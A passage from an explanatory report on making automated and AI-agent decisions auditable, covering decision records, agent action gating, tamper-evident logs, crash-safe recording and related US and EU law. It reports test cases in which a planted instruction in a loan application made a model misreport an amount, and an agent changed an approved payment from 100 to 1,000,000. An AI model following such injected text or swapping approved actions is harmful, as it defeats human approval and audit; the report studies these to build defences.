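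Arslan tested Janus on 50 invented loan applications, 12 of which openly asked for more than the lender's limit of €5,000. A language model extracted the amount from each application and recommended whether to approve the loan. Under Janus, a separate fixed program compared the amount with the limit. As a baseline, Arslan ran the same model outputs through an agent that paid out every loan the model approved.

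When the model's prompt stated the limit, neither system paid a loan above it. When the prompt omitted the limit, the model approved six loans above it. The plain agent paid all six, and Janus paid none. Arslan notes that adding a three-line check to the plain agent would have prevented the same payments. Unlike the check, Janus also produced a record from which the auditor's software could reproduce all 178 decisions in that run.

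The record covers the amount that the model declared, which may differ from the amount in the application. One application asked for €40,000 but contained a planted instruction to output €4,000, which the model did. The model later recommended declining the loan for an unrelated reason. In a stress test that approved everything, Janus paid the €4,000. The pointer "amount read: €4,000" would be accurate, but a reviewer who saw only that value would not notice the attack. When a model extracts or summarizes a signal, the pointer should therefore also identify its source document.

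Arslan found a more serious problem with approvals. In a test, a person approved a payment of 100, and the agent then changed the amount to 1,000,000. Janus had tied the approval to the attempt, not the amount, so it accepted the approval for the new payment. Its audit, which checked each decision against the facts stored with it, found nothing wrong. An approval in a decision pointer therefore needs a fingerprint of what the approver saw. Arslan changed Janus to tie each approval to its proposal, but later checks found five ways around that first fix.

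Janus gives the final decision to a fixed rule, which narrows the problem that language models pose. The company can establish exactly what the rule read, including the model's recommendation. It is still just as hard to establish why the model made that recommendation.

### Recorders outside the agent's control

If an agent writes its own log, it can leave things out or describe them wrongly. *K-Dense BYOK* (Brueckner, Patel and colleagues, 2026) presents a research assistant that keeps two records. The agent writes a notebook of its hypotheses and conclusions, while the surrounding application records the agent's actions in a separate log. The agent has no tool for writing to that log. Each line gives the tool, its inputs, the time, the model, and the files that the action read or wrote, with their fingerprints.

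Brueckner and colleagues label each connection between an action and a file by the strength of the evidence for it:

- *Observed* means that the application saw the connection, for example because a tool named the file it opened.
- *Inferred* means that the file changed while the action ran, but a neighboring action might have changed it.
- *Declared* means that the model merely asserted the connection. The application never upgrades this label.

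The same labels would suit a decision pointer for a language model. The items in the prompt are observed inputs, and the items the model cites are declared inputs.

The fingerprints also help detect outdated citations. If the agent describes a chart in its notebook and then redraws the chart to fix an error, the application marks the citation as stale. A payment report that cited the behavior score would need the same check if the fraud team later recalculated the score.

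When the agent runs a script, the application monitors it from outside by comparing the folder before and after. That comparison can show which files changed, but it can't by itself show which files the script only read. Brueckner and colleagues also compared their assistant with two commercial platforms, but they scored the finished work and did not test the log.

The payment company could use a gateway between the agent and the model's provider to record each prompt as it leaves. This would give a list of supplied items that doesn't depend on the agent's honesty. The list would miss anything the provider added to the prompt afterward.

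The recorder's position matters for actions as well. In Arslan's lending experiment, the agent's own software made the payments and complied with Janus's refusals, though nothing forced it to. Had it ignored a refusal, the log would have shown the refusal, but only the bank's records would have shown the payment. In another mode, Janus holds the request itself until the decision is on record.

### Storage, delay and privacy

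The pointers themselves take up little space. One of Arslan's test logs held 100 million events in 46 GiB, or about 490 bytes per event. The lending run wrote about 15 events per application. If payment events were similar in size, a company that decided on a million payments a day would need about 7 gigabytes a day, or 2.7 terabytes a year.

Keeping everything a language model read takes far more storage. The agent runs that Raj and colleagues used to test log reading had a median length of 286,000 tokens, or roughly a megabyte of text. A million such runs a day would fill about a terabyte. Much of that text repeats, since every prompt may contain the same instructions and policies, so the company can store each document once and refer to it by its fingerprint. If a record has to be cut short, it should be marked as incomplete. Brueckner and colleagues' application stores at most 200 file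 connections per action and reports how many it dropped.

Saving the record before acting also takes time. In Arslan's tests on a laptop, Janus added a median of about 5 milliseconds when it handled one decision at a time and 66 milliseconds when it handled 256 at once. The first delay is small compared with the payment program's limit of 200 milliseconds, but the second is about a third of it.

A detailed pointer also records sensitive information, such as how closely a customer's name resembles one on a watch list. Sharif's draft forbids raw inputs and outputs in the log and allows only fingerprints, with any original data kept in a separate system with its own access controls. This limits who can read the data, but if the company deletes the originals, the log is useless for reconstructing a decision, because a fingerprint can confirm that a copy is genuine but can't be turned back into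 the original.

A fingerprint may also fail to hide a short value. A score with two decimal places has only 101 possible values between 0 and 1, so anyone who knows the format can calculate the fingerprint of each one and find the match. Adding a long random value before calculating the fingerprint prevents this if the company keeps that value secret. Janus can instead encrypt a person's data and later destroy the key, which makes the data unreadable but leaves the rest of the log in place.

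### How an accurate pointer can mislead

Because an exact list of versions and fingerprints looks authoritative, readers may mistake it for a list of causes. It also includes any inputs that the system read but that made no difference to the decision. Calling the field "inputs read" instead of "reasons" would help prevent this confusion.

The pointer also covers only the inputs that the company chose to connect to the program. It proves that the program did not read the note, but it can't show whether the program should have. A reviewer who examined only the listed inputs would never ask that question, so the review still needs its list of every signal.

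Finally, the pointer may be wrong. The company can check it by applying the named version of the rule to the recorded inputs and comparing the result with the recorded action. For this payment, that check would miss the most important possible error. Suppose a bug made the program log the behavior score of 0.91 from the scoring service instead of the zero that the rule received. With a list-match score of 0.62 and a trusted customer, the rule releases the payment at either behavior score, so the false pointer would pass the check.

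To catch the bug, the company would have to stage a payment from an untrusted customer and deliver the high score late. The program would release the payment because it had a score of zero, but the pointer would lead to the logged score of 0.91, at which the rule calls for a hold.

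## How can an investigator know that the record is complete and unaltered?

A decision pointer is only as trustworthy as the log that holds it. After the fraud, someone who wanted to support the claim that "our model flagged it" could change the behavior score in the pointer from zero to 0.91, and reapplying the rule would not reveal the change.

### Hash chains

A hash chain makes such a change visible. Each entry carries a fingerprint calculated from its own content and the fingerprint of the entry before it. Shaw (2026), in *No Decision Without a Record*, gives the formula:

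*hᵢ = SHA-256(hᵢ₋₁ ‖ eᵢ)*

Here *eᵢ* is the entry, *hᵢ₋₁* is the previous fingerprint, and ‖ joins the two. SHA-256 is a standard function that turns any text into a 256-bit number. The chain starts from a fixed value, *h₀*.

A toy version, simple enough to check by hand, computes each fingerprint by multiplying the previous one by 7, adding the behavior score in hundredths, and keeping the last two digits. The starting value is 50, and the second entry is the fraudulent payment.

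| Entry | Behavior score | Fingerprint on file | Correct fingerprint if the second score becomes 0.91 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.35 | 85 | 85 |
| 2 | 0 | 95 | 86 |
| 3 | 0.12 | 77 | 14 |

Anyone who changes the second score must also replace the 95 with 86. The 77 then no longer fits, so they must recalculate it and every later fingerprint. The toy rule is weak because a score of 1.00 would also give 95. With SHA-256, finding two entries with the same fingerprint is not practical.

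The company that runs the log could still recalculate the whole chain in seconds. A digital signature would not prevent this, because the company holds the signing key. The investigator therefore needs a fingerprint that the company cannot change. If the company had given the 77 to an outside party, any rewritten version of the three entries would end in a different number. If it had done so before the fraud was discovered, nobody could have written those entries to suit the outcome.

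### Merkle trees

To check one payment against a lodged chain fingerprint, an investigator must read all the entries between them, including other customers' data. A Merkle tree avoids this by combining fingerprints in pairs. Suppose four entries have the fingerprints A, B, C and D. The company calculates one fingerprint from A and B, another from C and D, and a final one, called the root, from those two. To prove that the second entry belongs under the root, the company shows only the entry itself, fingerprint A, and the combined fingerprint of C and D.

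Such a proof needs 17 fingerprints for 100,000 entries. Beshane (2026), in *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System*, built and signed a tree of that size in 97 milliseconds, and checking one entry took about 4 microseconds. A company could therefore lodge a new root every minute with little computing time.

A dishonest company might keep two histories and give one root to a regulator and another to a customer. Independent witnesses can prevent this by each signing the same root. *NovaFabric* (Seyedkazemi Ardebili, 2026) describes a recorder for AI agents that supports such witnesses and timestamps from an outside authority. Janus, Arslan's system for controlling agents' actions, does not yet have witnesses or automatic lodging, but an auditor can check its log against a fingerprint obtained elsewhere.

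### What an intact chain can miss

A chain that matches a lodged fingerprint shows that nobody has changed its entries since the fingerprint was lodged, but the entries may have been false from the start. If a bug makes the payment program log 0.91 instead of the zero it used, the chain will preserve the wrong value. Seyedkazemi Ardebili and Arslan both warn that someone with the signing key can also write a false history that passes every later check.

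Some events may never reach the log. In an early version of NovaFabric, the records of network calls, file changes and human approvals were empty in every real run because the recorder had never been connected to the process it was supposed to observe. No error message appeared. Seyedkazemi Ardebili found the problem by listing the types of evidence each test scenario should produce and checking which were present.

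After the fixes, an average of 65% of the expected event types were present. The list of expected types included some that NovaFabric had no way to record, so this figure does not mean that it lost 35% of events. By its own records, NovaFabric captured all 130 model calls and all 430 calls to one kind of tool. A separate deployment provides stronger evidence, because NovaFabric's count of model calls there matched the model provider's ledger in all 13 periods compared.

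The newest entries may also be missing. If someone deletes the third entry in the toy chain, the remaining fingerprints, 85 and 95, are still correct, so the shorter chain verifies. Deleting the second entry would be obvious, because the third entry's fingerprint would then have to be 07.

Arslan's verifier originally missed deletions from the end of a log. It caught every case in its test suite, which removed sections from the middle, but it accepted a signed export with its end cut off. Arslan fixed this by checking a signature over the complete list of sections. Restoring an old backup of the whole log has the same effect as cutting off the end, and Beshane's prototype can't detect it either.

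A deposited fingerprint reveals that entries are missing from the end of the record only if they were written before the most recent deposit. In Shaw's tests, up to several hundred of the newest entries had no signed root covering them yet.

### Storing each decision before answering

A crash can also cut off the end of a log. A database may report that it has saved an entry while the entry is still only in memory, where a crash in the next fraction of a second can erase it. If the program has already acted on the decision recorded in that entry, the action has no record.

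In November 2026, Shaw reported a test of a service designed to prevent this. The service is part of a product called Oathpost and decides whether an AI agent may use a tool. It saves each decision to a hash chain on disk before returning it, and if the save fails, it returns no decision.

A chain can't show whether entries are missing from its end, so Shaw had the requesting program keep a separate list of every request and answer. After each run, a checker compared that list with the chain. The program sent about 30 requests a second for 75 seconds. In most tests, Shaw caused one fault after 20 seconds and repaired it 20 seconds later. Shaw tested 13 kinds of fault and a control without a fault, running each five times, for a total of 70 runs and 155,946 requests.

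| Condition (five runs each) | Decisions returned | Refused | No answer | No answer, but recorded | Answered after 2 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fault | 11,139 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Database killed | 8,335 | 2,804 | 0 | 0 | 221 |
| Network to database cut, then restored | 8,517 | 2,573 | 49 | 45 | 177 |
| Database slowed by 50 milliseconds each way | 8,609 | 2,321 | 209 | 149 | 316 |
| Storage full | 9,303 | 1,836 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
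| Deciding service killed three times | 9,555 | 352 | 1,232 | 4 | 833 |
| Memory store for counters killed | 9,494 | 1,645 | 0 | 0 | 1,092 |
| All 70 runs | 125,112 | 29,166 | 1,668 | 287 | 4,548 |

The checker found all 125,112 returned decisions in the chains. It found no duplicate or unrequested decisions, and every chain passed verification.

Shaw then did five more runs in which the database was allowed to confirm an entry before writing it to disk, and killed the database in each. Every run lost at least one decision that the requesting program had already received, seven in total, yet every chain still verified. This shows that the checker could detect missing decisions that checking the chain alone would miss.

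The finding that no decisions were missing is less certain than it seems from the number of requests. Entries are at risk mainly around the time of a fault, and most types of fault occurred only five times. Shaw built both the service and the checker, ran everything on one laptop, and did not test a power failure or a dishonest operator.

The last two columns show why an entry in such a log that approves a payment doesn't prove that the payment went out. In 287 cases, the service recorded a decision but the requesting program never received an answer. Another 4,548 answers took more than two seconds to arrive, and by then Oathpost's own client software would have stopped waiting.

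### The cost of waiting

In Shaw's test of one customer on one laptop, the service handled a median of 58.5 decisions a second while answering 99% of requests within half a second. The five repetitions ranged from 19.4 to 63.9. A company that decides on a million payments a day averages about 12 a second, so the service might be fast enough outside busy periods.

Each customer has a separate chain, and entries must join it one at a time. Each entry occupied the chain for about 13 milliseconds, including about 2.5 milliseconds waiting for the disk. Most of the rest was spent communicating with the database and preparing the entry, so a faster disk would help little. Four customers together completed about three times as many decisions as one.

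Waiting for the disk slowed Beshane's prototype far more. It handled 27,193 requests a second when it answered without waiting and about 242 when it waited before each answer. Janus reduces this slowdown by letting many entries share one wait.

### How Janus and NovaFabric compare

Janus, like Oathpost, saves the decision before allowing the action. Arslan killed it 225 times at chosen points, and it always recovered to the same outcome as an uninterrupted run. In a separate 72-hour test, its log survived 81,033 crashes and restarts undamaged. However, when Arslan killed the main copy and switched to a backup, Janus lost one of 40 confirmed entries. The log still passed verification despite the missing entry, as the chains in Shaw's control runs had.

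NovaFabric, by contrast, never lets recording delay the agent. Seyedkazemi Ardebili tested its storage with 314 computers uploading finished recordings, and all 41,774 accepted recordings were still in storage afterward. At the peak, the slowest 1% of uploads took about 27 seconds or more. The test covered only what happened after an upload, so it could not detect events dropped while the agent was running.

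It did reveal another silent failure. The database that should have indexed the recordings contained no tables. The server reported success for every upload, but wrote nothing to the index and logged no error. The recordings survived, but an operator would have believed they were indexed.

### Refusing to act or acting with a gap

When logging fails, a system can either refuse to act or act and leave a gap marker. This is an entry that records that something happened without a recorded decision. Oathpost lets users choose either option for each agent role. If they choose to let the system act, the client software saves the marker to its own disk first.

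Shaw tested both settings with 17,810 calls during normal operation and three kinds of failure. With the strict setting, no action went ahead without a recorded approval. With the other setting, every action left a decision, a gap marker, or both. In 65 cases it left both, because the client gave up waiting and acted, and the service recorded its decision afterward. An investigator who counted decisions and gap markers separately would count those actions twice.

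At a million payments a day, refusing to act during a 20-second outage would delay about 230 payments, nearly all of them legitimate. The delays would affect customers immediately, and they would complain to the company. If the company continued instead, the harm would fall mainly on the victim of any fraud in those 20 seconds, who would have no record of why the payment went through. The company therefore has a reason to prefer continuing, which is also Oathpost's default.

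Refusing is better for payments and other actions that are hard to reverse. Continuing makes more sense for a harmless lookup, or when a delay could hurt someone, as with a medical alarm. The marker is then essential because it shows a reviewer that evidence is missing. Without it, the reviewer might assume that nothing happened or fill the gap with whatever story fits the outcome.

According to Seyedkazemi Ardebili's second report on *NovaFabric* (October 2026), its recorder now notes dropped events in a file that the seal protects, and an optional strict mode lets users refuse to continue with a degraded recording.

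### Who should hold the record

The payment company runs the pipeline, keeps the log and would have to explain the loss. Seyedkazemi Ardebili writes that a provider recording its own ecosystem "is not an independent witness of it". The same is true of a company that records its own payments.

Giving an outside party a full copy of the log would protect it against deletion but expose customers' data. Giving that party only the roots avoids this exposure. The company could still destroy the log, but it could not alter entries covered by a root without detection. For a dispute over one payment, this protection may be enough, since a missing entry would count against the company.

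People on the other side of a transaction can also hold evidence. Beshane's service gives each requester a signed receipt that identifies the stored entry and states whether it was safely on disk. If the entry later disappears, the requester can use the receipt to challenge the operator. The investigator should get the key for checking the signature from an independent source, because a forger could supply a false receipt with a matching key.

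Outside records can confirm only what they captured. Volvo's recorders, for example, could confirm the Uber car's speed but not its classifications. The payment company's bank could show which payments went out, but not which scores the program had read. If an outside vendor ran the scoring service, it could show when it sent the 0.91, which would help an investigator check the pointer's indication that no score arrived in time.

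The company should therefore save each pointer before it releases the payment and lodge a root every minute. An investigator could then compare the pointers with the bank's list. A payment without a pointer would mean that an entry is missing, and a recorded release with no matching payment would mean that nobody carried out the decision.

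## What do laws and courts require of records and of reasons given later?

The payment company could keep all these records by choice, but some laws require companies to log events, report incidents or hand over evidence. Others hold a decision-maker to the reasons it had at the time, which limits how it may explain the decision afterward.

### The reasons an agency gave when it acted

US courts judge a federal agency's decision on the grounds the agency gave when it acted. The Supreme Court set out this rule in *Securities and Exchange Commission v. Chenery Corporation* (1943). The managers of a utility holding company had bought 12,407 of its preferred shares while the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) was considering their plans to reorganize it. The SEC approved a plan that converted other preferred shares into stock in the new company but required the managers to give theirs up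 at cost plus 4% interest. The SEC found no fraud and said it was only applying principles that courts had already established for people in positions of trust.

The Supreme Court found that courts had established no such principle. By then, the SEC had a better argument, that its long experience with reorganizations justified a strict rule for managers who control the process. The Court agreed that the SEC had broad powers to protect investors, but refused to uphold the order on a ground the SEC had not used when it issued the order, saying it would judge the SEC by what it did, "not by what it might have done".

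Courts are more lenient with other decisions. An appeals court will uphold a lower court's correct result even if the judge gave the wrong reason, because sending the case back would waste time. Courts also regularly uphold federal laws on grounds that Congress never stated, as *The Constitutional Foundations of Chenery* points out. The Supreme Court was stricter with the SEC because Congress had given the policy judgment to the agency, and a court could not make that judgment for the agency.

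Justice Hugo Black objected that the SEC could just reword its decision. He was partly right, since the SEC ruled against the managers again and the Supreme Court sided with the agency in 1947, in *SEC v. Chenery Corp*. The rule can make an agency commit publicly to a reason, but it cannot show that the officials actually decided for that reason.

The Supreme Court's *Department of Homeland Security v. Regents of the University of California* (2020) applied the rule to DACA, a program that protected about 700,000 people from deportation who had come to the United States as children. In September 2017, Acting Secretary Elaine Duke ended the program because the Attorney General had concluded that it was illegal. Nine months later, after courts had found flaws in that explanation, her successor, Kirstjen Nielsen, defended the decision with three reasons:

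- The program was illegal.
- Even if it was legal, its legality was doubtful enough to justify ending it.
- Ending it was good policy, partly because it would send a message that the government enforced immigration law.

The Court considered only Nielsen's first reason, since Duke's memorandum contained neither of the others. Nielsen could have made a new decision for new reasons, but because she chose to defend the old one, she could only elaborate on the original reason. Justice Brett Kavanaugh argued that the rule against later reasons should restrict lawyers in court, not the agency itself. The majority replied that "the problem is the timing, not the speaker". It worried that an agency might offer late reasons just to help its case, and that opponents would have to keep responding to new ones.

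Duke's own reasoning then failed because the Attorney General's objection concerned benefits such as work permits, and Duke had not considered withdrawing those while still protecting people from deportation.

The rule limits new justifications, not new evidence, so a re-run made months after an incident can still show what the payment program read. Under the Court's standard, the company could explain in more detail why it counts a late score as zero, but it could not defend the release by citing a check of the customer's history that it ran the next day.

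### The reasons for refusing credit

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, require a US lender that refuses credit to give the applicant specific reasons or explain how to get them. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's official commentary, *Comment for 1002.9*, requires the reasons to describe factors "actually considered or scored". If a person made the decision, that person must have actually reviewed those factors.

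This resembles the distinction between a signal that a pipeline produced and one that was used in the decision. Some lenders first score an application and then have a person assess it. If the score alone leads to the refusal, the reasons must come from the score. If the application passes the scoring stage but the person refuses it, the reasons must come from the person's assessment. If the score is borderline and the person refuses the application, the reasons must come from both. A worrying document that wasn't considered at either stage can't be a reason, however well it would explain the refusal.

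The lender must give the principal reasons, but the CFPB accepts more than one way to select them from a score. A lender can compare the applicant's points with the average for people who barely passed, or with the average for all applicants. The factors with the largest shortfalls become the reasons. Suppose an invented lender requires 90 points:

| Factor | Applicant's points | Average of those who barely passed | Shortfall | Average of all applicants | Shortfall |
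|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment history | 30 | 40 | 10 | 50 | 20 |
| Existing debt | 20 | 35 | 15 | 32 | 12 |
| Age of accounts | 10 | 15 | 5 | 18 | 8 |
| Total | 60 | 90 | 30 | 100 | 40 |

The first method ranks existing debt highest, and the second ranks payment history highest. Neither factor is a but-for cause if the alternative is the average for applicants who barely passed, because raising both factors to that level would bring the total to only 85, and the lender would still refuse.

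For a more complex model, a lender can use SHAP or a similar method to find the inputs that lowered the score most, then give those as written reasons. For this simple score, SHAP would give the same shortfalls as the table if its reference set were the same group of applicants.

The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) warned that after-the-fact explanations only approximate a model and that lenders must be able to validate them, which may be impossible for some models. Lenders were not allowed to use a model if they could not give accurate reasons for its decisions. The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023) added that lenders must not just tick the nearest reason on a sample form. For example, if an algorithm refused someone because of their profession, "insufficient projected income" would probably not be specific enough.

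The CFPB withdrew both circulars on May 12, 2025, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance*. That removed its main statements on AI and refusals, but the duty remains because the circulars only interpreted existing law. For instance, the warning against ticking the nearest reason also appears in the commentary on Regulation B's sample forms.

The CFPB then amended Regulation B, effective July 21, 2026. The law firm Cooley's summary, *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*, lists three main changes: the CFPB eliminated the test for practices that unintentionally disadvantage a protected group, narrowed the ban on discouraging applicants, and restricted special credit programs for disadvantaged groups. None of these concerns the statement of reasons. *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026) reports that two organizations sued over the changes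 on October 29.

An accurate reason can still reveal an unfair practice. In November 2026, the Federal Reserve warned that rent and employment records can act as proxies for unlawful discrimination, according to PYMNTS's *Fed's AI Warning Puts Banks' Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (2026). PYMNTS adds that an applicant's rights after a refusal depend on how the lender obtained the rental history, so the lender needs to know both whether it used a signal and where the signal came from.

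### Logs under the EU AI Act

Article 12 of the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk systems, such as those that assess creditworthiness or screen job applicants, to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must cover events that help identify risks and substantial modifications, support monitoring after the system is sold, and let the organization using the system monitor its operation.

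Article 12 does not require most systems to record which inputs each decision used. A log with separate entries for a finished score, a stored note and a released payment could meet the general requirement without showing that the program never opened the note. The payment company may not have to meet that requirement, because the Act's high-risk category for credit scoring excludes systems that detect financial fraud.

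The Act sets more specific logging requirements for remote biometric identification, which includes searching for a face from surveillance video. The logs must record the time of each use, the reference database, the input data that led to a match, and the people who verified the result. In a case like the arrest of Robert Williams, the logs would include the image and the examiner's name, but the Act does not expressly require a record of why the examiner rejected the other candidates.

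Article 19 requires providers to keep the logs they control for a period suited to the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise. Six months would be enough for a customer who notices a fraud after six weeks, but not for someone like Williams, whom Detroit police arrested ten months after the search that produced his name.

The Act originally set August 2, 2026 as the start date for these duties. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing them until December 2, 2027 at the latest for uses such as credit scoring and hiring, and August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products. A company should check the current consolidated text of the Act before relying on any of these dates.

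### Does an early report fix the cause too soon?

Article 73 requires providers of high-risk systems to report a serious incident to the authorities as soon as they establish a causal link between the system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one. If someone has died, suspicion of a link is enough. Providers therefore don't need to prove that the system caused the incident, or know which part of it was responsible, before they report.

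Two US states have their own deadlines for developers of the most advanced models. California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, as The Paypers reported in *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026).

| Law | Ordinary deadline | Shorter deadlines |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | 15 days after becoming aware of the incident | 10 days after a death; 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement |
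| California, SB 53 | 15 days after discovering the incident | 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| New York, RAISE Act | 72 hours after determining that an incident occurred | – |

New York's three-day reporting period starts when a developer determines that an event counts as an incident, while California's 15-day period starts when the developer discovers the event. A developer that takes ten days to make that determination could therefore report to New York on day 13, only two days before its California deadline.

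The report's required contents matter more than its deadline. California's reporting form must cover the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved internal use of a model. A developer can supply all of this without naming a faulty component. It may still have to make a broad causal judgment, because some kinds of reportable incident involve harm that resulted from a model.

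The risk is greater when a form includes a question about the likely cause, as the European Commission's template does. A named cause may sway later reviewers, as another person's verdict did in Curley and colleagues' experiment. The size of that effect in incident reviews is unknown. A company that has named a cause to a regulator also has a reason to defend it.

Waiting longer could leave authorities unable to warn other users and allow evidence to disappear. Article 73 reduces the pressure by allowing an incomplete first report, followed by a complete one. The provider must also investigate, and must inform the authorities before altering the system in ways that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. A payment company under this duty would have to report before raising its time limit if the change could make the late score harder to study.

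Three days is enough to report what happened and preserve the logs, but often too little to establish a cause. An early deadline is therefore reasonable if regulators accept "not yet known" as an answer and do not treat a later correction as evidence of dishonesty.

### When a court presumes the cause

The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers products, including software, that reach the market or enter service after December 9, 2026. A person seeking compensation must normally prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused damage. The directive helps claimants who cannot examine how the product works.

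A claimant who presents enough facts and evidence to make a claim plausible can ask the court to order the defendant to disclose the relevant evidence it holds. The order must be necessary and proportionate, and the court must protect trade secrets. If the defendant doesn't comply, the court presumes that the product was defective.

Once a defect is established, the court presumes that it caused the damage if the damage is typical of that defect. The court must also presume a defect, a causal link or both if the claimant faces excessive difficulty proving them, especially because of technical complexity, and shows that they are likely. The defendant can rebut any of these presumptions.

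Suppose a household robot runs into someone, and its maker has no record of the robot's sensor readings. A court could hold the maker liable without anyone finding out whether a sensor, a map or the planning software was at fault. That may be a fair way to decide who pays, but an engineer who treated the judgment as a diagnosis might repair the wrong part. The presumptions also give the maker a reason to keep detailed records, which it may need to rebut the claim.

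The directive would not help the victim of the payment fraud because it covers injury, property damage, and the loss of data not used for professional purposes, but not purely financial loss.

### Events or inputs?

None of these laws requires a decision pointer for every automated decision. Regulation B comes closest, because it requires lenders to keep the written or recorded information they used to evaluate a consumer's application, along with the statement of reasons, for 25 months. But a lender can keep everything in one file, including documents that nobody read, without marking which items the decision used. The AI Act gives people affected by certain high-risk decisions a right to an explanation of the system's role and the decision's main elements, but that right doesn't require a record of each input either.

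A lender could therefore keep the complete file and still be unable to prove that its stated reasons were the factors it actually considered. The pointer would let the lender check the reasons against the inputs before sending the notice, instead of reconstructing them when the applicant complains. The lender can send the notice up to 30 days after receiving a complete application.
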